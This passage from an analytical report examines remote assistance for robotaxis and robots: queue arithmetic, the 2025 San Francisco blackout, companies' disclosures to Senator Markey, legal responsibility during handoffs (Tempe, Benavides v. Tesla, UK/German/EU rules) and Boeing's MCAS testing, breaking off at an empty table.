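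An operator takes 30 seconds to answer each request, and the robot stays stopped until it gets the answer. The 70 operators can answer 140 requests a minute. If each running robot sends two requests an hour, the fleet sends about 100 a minute and the operators are busy about 70 per cent of the time. As long as requests arrive independently, fewer than one in 100 will have to wait for a free operator. About 50 robots are stopped at any moment, and operators are already working on nearly all of their requests.

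Now the rate triples, so that each running robot asks every ten minutes. The fleet initially sends 300 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 160 a minute. This growth slows down because stopped robots send no new requests. If R robots are running, they send R/10 requests a minute, while the operators return 140 robots a minute to work. The backlog stops growing when these are equal:

R/10 = 140, so R = 1,400.

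The other 1,600 robots are stopped. The operators release them at 140 a minute, so each one is stopped for 1,600/140, or about 11.4 minutes, to get 30 seconds of help. More generally, when N robots share operators who can answer C requests a minute, and each robot runs for T minutes between requests, an overloaded system keeps each robot stopped for

N/C − T minutes.

About 1,000 robots are stopped after 10 minutes and nearly 1,400 after 20. Once the request rate returns to normal, the operators need about 24 minutes to clear the backlog.

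In a real emergency the requests may also be harder to answer. If each request took a minute to answer, only 700 robots would keep running, and the other 2,300 would be stopped for about 33 minutes each. Even with 30-second answers, the company would need about 200 operators on duty at the tripled rate to keep them busy no more than 70 per cent of the time.

Independent requests would practically never cause such a surge. If they average 100 a minute, the standard deviation is 10, so 300 in a minute would be 20 standard deviations above the average. But a single cause that affects many robots at once can triple the rate within minutes, so a company that studied years of ordinary demand could wrongly conclude that 70 operators were plenty.

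A shared pool of operators can also spread the delay to places where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a power cut in one city affects 800 of the 3,000 robots, and each of them requests help every three minutes while the rest still do so every half hour. If the operators answer requests in order of arrival, each request will stop a robot for about seven minutes. At any moment, about 560 robots will be stopped in the city without power and about 410 in other cities. The company could limit this by reserving some operators for each city, but those operators would be idle more often on normal days.

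### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

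While San Francisco officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised the evidence from a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. At least 63 times, somebody had to retrieve a Waymo car manually, and first responders removed at least two of the cars. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

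SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, while The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. These are probably counts of the same events, and one car may have stopped several times. The 1,600 robots in the worked queue are a coincidentally similar number, all stopped at the same moment in an invented fleet. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the real cars blocked traffic, so the duration is unknown. According to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), Waymo's lawyer had refused in January to say how many cars had stalled because of the delays, calling the number a "trade secret".

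City dispatchers also faced delays on Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. They called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had slowed the hotline too. A fire crew blocked by a robotaxi therefore couldn't count on a prompt answer to either the car's request or its own call. A hotline for emergency services needs staff who cannot be reassigned to other requests.

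CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives another cause: the 5G mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. This may have stranded some cars, but it can't explain a backlog of requests, because a car without a connection couldn't have sent one. Waymo's account fits the delays better, although it comes from the company whose arrangements failed.

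Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of operators would cause. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that still can't move because the car in front is waiting for an answer. Starting with the car at the front would clear the junction faster, but the software can identify that car only if it treats the cars as a group.

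Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. But the cars' software and Waymo's staffing were closely connected. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and acknowledged after the blackout that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

The earlier rule for when to ask shows why the checks stopped being worthwhile. If a ten-minute wait in a junction raises the penalty for a request from 5 to 500, the gap between the machine's error probability and the operator's has to be 100 times as large before asking is worthwhile. A car with a fixed threshold will keep asking for confirmations that are no longer worth the wait.

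The cars also waited in bad places. According to Smith, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably a level 3 system, since a level 4 car should handle its own fallback. If the cars had pulled over to the kerb before the junction, the backlog would still have delayed their passengers but left the road clearer for everyone else.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so they cross dark signals more decisively. At the hearing it also described extra training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising operational problems. It would not say when it would have more capacity. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained that her responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused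 Waymos*, Waymo replied that responders had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it did not want them to become the default way of moving them.

Information about power cuts doesn't help with other disruptions. During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several Waymo cars needed towing after their batteries ran out in heavy traffic, as KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports. Remote operators could not have moved a car with a flat battery. The mayor then asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

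### Planning for requests that come together

Requests for help tend to come at the same time in the emergencies when people most need the roads clear. The same event can also damage the mobile network, block tow trucks and keep operators from getting to work. After the blackout, Koopman said regulators should require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings, who wrote the drone study with Mitchell and has advised the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

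Backup staff are expensive. To keep 70 people on duty around the clock, a company needs 11,760 hours of work a week, or 336 employees who each spend 35 hours at their desks. Keeping 200 on duty would take 960 employees. The company could instead train other employees to answer the simpler requests and call them in when necessary, but they would have to start quickly, because in the worked example 1,000 robots are already stopped after ten minutes.

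An operator's answer can also apply to many robots at once. An operator might confirm once that the traffic signals in a district are dark, and the software could then apply the four-way-stop rule to every car there. This would remove most repeated requests, but a mistake would affect every car. A second person should therefore check the instruction, and it should expire unless somebody renews it.

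The cheapest measure may be to take robots off the road before the queue forms. At the tripled rate, 70 operators can keep only 1,400 robots running, however many are on the street. If the company parks 1,530 of its 3,000 robots, the operators can keep up with the rest. There are still 1,400 robots working, but the 1,530 are in parking spaces instead of stopped in junctions. In practice the company would park more than this, because the calculation leaves the operators no spare time. The robots must also be able to reach a parking space without help.

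Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes something similar in its letter to Senator Markey. It monitors its operators' workload in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more operators or transfers requests to another centre. Zoox doesn't say what workload prompts these steps or how quickly it takes them.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's agents worked in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March. The table combines these findings with the companies' letters.

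| | Location of operators | Driving licence | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aurora** | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
| **May Mobility** | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No |
| **Motional** | Nevada | US, except a few staff with disabilities | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No |
| **Nuro** | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| **Tesla** | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
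| **Waymo** | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from the Philippines | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool |
| **Zoox** | United States | US | Worst case 333 ms | No |

None of the companies disclosed how often its operators intervene. May Mobility replied that its rate was changing quickly and that comparisons would mislead because companies don't measure it in a standard way. Waymo called the data a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests was not material, since its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. Motional said only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that this has fallen to about 6 per cent as its cars have become better at getting around them. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

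Markey's original letter illustrates the problem of definitions. It cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things, although Markey's office calls the discrepancy unexplained.

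Waymo is right that a raw count of operators would reveal little about safety, but outsiders cannot judge a company's staffing without knowing how many requests need a human answer. In the worked queue example, 70 operators are enough if each robot sends a request every 30 minutes, but far too few if it sends one every ten. It would be more useful to disclose how often vehicles stop to wait for an answer and how long the slowest 1 per cent of answers take, with separate figures for emergencies.

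Markey's office objects to overseas operators over delay, security and knowledge of American roads. It notes that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from Waymo's American centres, and that foreign laws may apply to the data. Waymo replies that the network's route matters more than distance, since its two American locations are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The company also encrypts its communications and requires secure hardware to log in.

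The extra 100 milliseconds add little to an agent's thinking time. The longest delays matter more than typical ones, and Waymo gave no worst-case figure. Waymo said a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but that average can still include very long waits on a few bad days, as happened during the blackout.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and retrains all its agents every six months. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, contact with the police and other complex events. Markey's office considers an American licence a basic safeguard because applicants must pass a test on the rules of the road. But the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so working in the United States does not prevent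 such errors. Testing agents on the kinds of request they will answer and the rules for each city would check the relevant knowledge more directly than either licence.

Work schedules also differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days at a time. May Mobility's agents work shorter daytime shifts and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's operators spend about seven and a half hours of a shift at their desks and work no more than five days in a row. None of the letters includes a comparison of error rates at the start and end of a shift, which would show whether the longer shifts are safe.

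Waymo's main argument for its arrangement is that its agents advise the car, which does the driving. Its own figures partly support this. With 70 agents on duty and 400,000 rides a week, agents have less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. That is too little time to drive the cars or watch each one throughout its journey. The figures do not show how often a car would have been stuck without an agent's help.

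Waymo also spreads its agents across four centres, so that work can move elsewhere if one fails. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme against the industry's recommended practice. Waymo says that the programme passed and that the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving. The requests in December exceeded the capacity of the whole system, so spare centres and good training would not have prevented that backlog.

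Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. He also announced legislation covering operators' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting. Limits on location and delay would not have prevented the backlog, but reporting rules could show how much spare capacity each company has.

### Remote assistance compared with remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows its operators to drive a car remotely. They may take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Because Tesla's operators can drive its cars, Markey's office finds it especially worrying that the company has not disclosed how often they intervene. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road. As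 of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. If the video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver and the command takes as long to return, the car responds at least half a second after the moment shown on the screen, before counting the driver's reaction time. At 30 mph, it travels 6.7 metres in that half second. In remote assistance, the car's own sensors and software handle whatever happens in the meantime, so delay mostly makes the car wait longer, unless it acts on an answer that is out of date.

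Remote driving also takes far more of an operator's time. A remote driver can attend to only one vehicle, so the fan-out is one during the drive. Even rare drives reduce capacity: if one request in 100 in the worked queue example became a five-minute drive, the average handling time would rise from 30 to 32.7 seconds, and the 70 operators could answer about 128 requests a minute instead of 140.

If the connection drops during remote driving, the car loses its driver while moving and must brake or take over at once. But a car that loses its remote assistant can carry on driving or pull over, provided it can do so without advice. Markey's office doubts that cars will always be able to. Remote assistance can also fail because the car accepts wrong advice, rejects good advice or waits too long for advice.

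Low-speed remote driving could have helped in San Francisco to move cars that operators couldn't get going with advice alone. Five operators spending five minutes on each car could have cleared all 63 cars that needed manual retrieval in about an hour. They would have needed a reliable video link to every car during a power cut, and colleagues available to handle the queue of confirmation requests.

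## Settling who is responsible during the handoff

A remote driver who moves a stranded robotaxi is clearly its driver. It is harder to tell who is responsible while a car waits for a remote operator's answer, or when it acts on a wrong one. A company should decide who is responsible in these cases before it starts operating, because after a crash everyone involved has a reason to argue that somebody else was in charge.

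Responsibility is hard to settle partly because the word can refer to control, a duty to act, punishment or payment. Suppose a level 3 car issues a takeover request but hits a stationary van before the car's driver responds. The car had control, the driver had a duty to take over, and the manufacturer had a duty to give her enough time. Police can charge the driver but not the software, and an insurer will probably pay the van's owner.

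### Where the gaps open

If responsibility passes to the driver as soon as the request sounds, she has to answer for a car she isn't yet driving. On the curve fitted earlier to Körber's drivers, half would take more than three seconds to touch the controls, and at 100 km/h the car covers 83 metres in that time. But if she has no duty until she takes the wheel, she can ignore the request without consequences.

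A workable rule separates the manufacturer's duties from the driver's. The manufacturer remains responsible for the driving until the driver accepts control. The driver has a duty to respond once she has had a fair chance to notice the request to take over. If she misses the deadline, the car must still carry out its fallback, and she may have to explain why she wasn't in a position to take over, for example if she was in the back seat.

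Remote advice creates a different gap in responsibility. The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus never controlled the Waymo car, but the car moved off after receiving the answer. Waymo could blame the agent, and the agent could reply that the car had its own cameras and was supposed to reject bad advice.

If the car had hit a child, this distinction would matter little to the family if one company had both designed the car and employed the agent, but more if the agent worked for a contractor. It would matter most to the agent, who may be the only person identified in the log.

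### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and to take over in an emergency without waiting for a signal, which made her a continuous supervisor rather than a standby driver.

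The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **6 s** | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| **5.6 s** | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| **5.2 to 1.5 s** | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
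| **1.2 s** | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| **0.2 s** | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| **0.02 s** | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

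Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. The car had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but was less than four metres from the point of impact when it alerted Vasquez.

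The same system handled planned handoffs much better. Before leaving its mapped area, it gave the operator an early alert, and if she didn't take over, it sounded another and began to slow down. But in an emergency, she had to notice the danger herself.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of her time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On an earlier lap, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

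Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person and installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. This allowed it to run more test cars. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber knew that some operators broke its ban on phones, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

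The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

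Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. The county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. She returned the file so that another office could consider charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. KTNV reported that her offence could be reclassified as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

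The software had control, but Vasquez had the duty to act, and only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. Uber settled with the family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test eight days after the crash. But no criminal court examined Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and restrict automatic braking.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

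One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining the reactor's cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators inferred from another reading that there was plenty. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring faults and its designers had not provided a direct indicator of the water level.

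Technical standards can also leave the human operator with the blame. Elish argues that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handoff then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. The driver of a level 3 car could be blamed in the same way if the car gives the fixed amount of time a standard requires, even if that is too short for many drivers.

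The public does not always blame the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that an operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines immediately, as in Tempe, where the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Her inference is based on a handful of cases and concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

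An operator can be limited by a bad system and still be culpable. Vasquez had been trained to watch for pedestrians, knew that phones were forbidden and had a clear view of the road. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. She wrote about Tempe from a preliminary report, when it was unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or the car's tablet. The final report makes Vasquez a much less sympathetic example.

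*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, makes the case for Vasquez by asking whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

 

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It is harder to say whether Uber could expect one person to stay attentive for a whole shift on a familiar route. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* recommends minimising the situations in which responsibility falls on someone in "monitoring mode", or giving that person effective prompts.

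Finding Vasquez culpable does not reduce Uber's responsibility, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Vasquez was at fault for not leaving her phone in a bag, which almost anyone could have done. Nobody can watch a reliable machine for hours without lapses in attention, so Uber should have guarded against them. The better objection to the outcome is that the criminal law dealt with only one of these failures.

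### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

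In August 2025, a jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee's inattention was as plain as Vasquez's, but it did not clear Tesla of liability. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

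Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was pending that summer (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to rule that manufacturers have no duty to fit non-standard features. A ruling on that point could affect how far manufacturers must guard against inattentive drivers.

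Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, failing that, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages. If the court counted only the $42.6 million above as compensatory damages, the cap would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. Until the court rules, the verdict is a weak guide to what other manufacturers will have to pay.

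### How five sets of rules divide responsibility

Legislators have tried to settle some of these questions in advance. The rules in the table apply to different machines, so a company cannot choose among them.

| | Before the handoff | During the handoff | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK: car with a person at the controls** | Approved company, for how the car drives | The same company, until the person takes over or the allotted time runs out | The person, as driver |
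| **Germany: driverless vehicle** | Vehicle's keeper and manufacturer | Technical supervisor, for approving a manoeuvre; vehicle must be able to refuse it | Keeper and manufacturer; supervisor still answers for a careless approval |
| **California: driverless vehicle** | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; a remote assistant advises or a remote driver drives | Manufacturer, which receives any notice of a violation |
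| **EU AI Act: high-risk system** | Provider, for the design; deployer, for choosing competent overseers | Overseer, within the authority the deployer has given | Deployer, for monitoring and records |
| **EU Machinery Regulation: autonomous mobile machine** | Manufacturer, for a safe machine and a means of supervision | Supervisor, who may stop, restart or move the machine to safety | Manufacturer, for the design; employer, under workplace safety law |

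Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person at the controls is the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person has immunity from offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding, but still has duties such as insuring it. When the person needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand, which starts a period long enough for them to prepare and take control. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a similar demand.

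The immunity ends when the user-in-charge takes control or the period runs out. This settles most of the uncertainty about responsibility between request and acceptance, because the person does not become answerable as soon as the alert sounds. But someone who sleeps through the alert has a driver's legal duties once the period ends, even though they are not driving. The Act therefore requires the car to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. When a self-driving car injures someone, the insurer generally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Much of the scheme still depends on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

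Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres but need not watch it continuously. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, it must first enter a minimal risk condition, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves, the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

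This is the clearest legal answer to the problem in Austin. The supervisor is responsible for approving the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer is responsible for a vehicle that cannot reject a dangerous one. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company operating it, is liable without proof of fault, so injured people don't have to prove whose check failed.

In April 2026, California adopted new rules that cover remote drivers and remote assistants. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that both groups need training, a valid driving licence and the means to immobilise the vehicle. A foreign licence is acceptable, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can qualify.

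Police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents this as a way to cite companies for their vehicles' violations. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty and it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. The DMV can, however, restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours when public safety requires it.

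The rules also require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and to report vehicles that become immobilised in a traffic lane. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and leaves after receiving advice would not count, so the reports could miss most of a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

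There is less to compare at the federal level. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in a letter to investigate remote assistance, but the letter is not a proposed rule, and the subjects he has announced for legislation do not include who is responsible for bad advice.

More generally, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations using the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If similar duties had applied to Uber, they would have covered its managers' choices as well as Vasquez's attention. But these articles do not determine who compensates a victim, and they mostly do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

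The two articles also do not yet bind high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots that move around a workplace. The manufacturer must provide a supervisory function that warns a person about dangerous situations, and the machine must not run in autonomous mode without this function. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area directly or on a screen. In the hypothetical hospital, the operator can also choose a route past a blocked corridor. The design team would have to check whether the regulation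 allows this as part of supervision or treats it as another kind of control.

### A worked responsibility table

Laws leave many details to the companies involved. Suppose a company runs delivery robots and hires a contractor to supply remote drivers. A skip blocks the pavement, so a robot stops by the wall and sends an operator a request to drive it through a car park at walking pace. The operator has 60 seconds to accept. The table shows one way to divide the responsibilities in this case.

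| | Who has control | What must happen | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request sent, 0 s** | Robot, standing still | Robot shows the task and deadline; operator accepts or refuses | Company, for where the robot waits; operator, only for ignoring a request while free to take it |
| **Request accepted, 20 s** | Operator, once the robot confirms the transfer | Operator drives, and stops if the view is poor; robot brakes if the link fails | Operator, for careless driving; contractor, for training; company, for video, link and brakes |
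| **Timeout, 60 s without acceptance** | Robot | Robot stays parked and cancels the offer of control; duty manager sends someone | Company, for the fallback and for having too few operators |
| **Control returned** | Operator, until the robot confirms that it has taken over | Operator reports what the robot can't sense; robot checks its surroundings and refuses control if a check fails | Operator, for a careless report; company, for the robot's checks and its driving afterwards |

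The company's insurer should pay injured people in every case, whoever was responsible during the handoff. The company can then claim from the contractor if their contract allows it. A cyclist with a broken wrist would not have to prove whether the robot or the operator had control at the time of the accident.

If the operator only gives advice, the robot stays in control throughout. The company is responsible for how the robot acts on the advice, and the operator is responsible for giving it carelessly. Whether advising or taking control, an operator who cannot see enough must be free to refuse without penalty.

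The division of responsibility works only if the records show what happened. Suppose the operator accepts control at 20 seconds, the video freezes at 30 and the robot runs over a pedestrian's foot at 33. The robot should have braked when the video stopped, so the company is responsible for that failure. The operator should also have stopped if the screen warned that the picture was old, but had no reason to if it displayed the last frame as though it were live. A log of steering commands alone would show the operator driving into a pedestrian, so the company must also record the age of the video and what was on the screen.

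## Testing whether the handoff works

To find out whether a handoff will work before it is needed, a company has to test the machine and the operator together, in conditions close to those the operator will face. A test can mislead if it presents an easier problem than a real failure would, as Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX did.

### What Boeing's simulations left out

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel,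 but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator:

- they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure
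- countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column
- they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised

Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a cause of the movement, such as a faulty sensor, so the pilots experienced none of the other effects such a fault would have. Their control column did not shake to warn of a stall, and they got no alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

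The crews in the accidents faced all of these at once. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. During take-off, the captain's column began to shake, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, but it activated again, more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

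On 10 March 2019, the readings from the two sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by about 59 degrees. The crew discussed the switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor and then apparently used them, which was the central step of the emergency procedure. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

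A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They countered several movements before cutting off the motor. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they cut it off for good and landed safely. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so its conclusion concerns the test more than the cause of the crashes.

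Boeing told the investigators that it had focused on how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever caused it. But the cause determines what else the pilot sees, hears and feels. A team testing a robot should therefore introduce a fault at its source, for instance by covering a sensor, and let the system produce whatever alerts follow. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had noted in 2002 that such methods were lacking.

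### A test programme for the hospital robots

Koopman (2026) lists, in order, the steps that remote help depends on. The machine has to detect the difficulty and reduce the risk, its request for help has to get through, a skilled person has to be free, and that person has to understand the situation. A test that starts with the request already on an operator's screen skips all but the last of these steps.

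The table applies this to the invented hospital.

| Condition | How the hospital could test it | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
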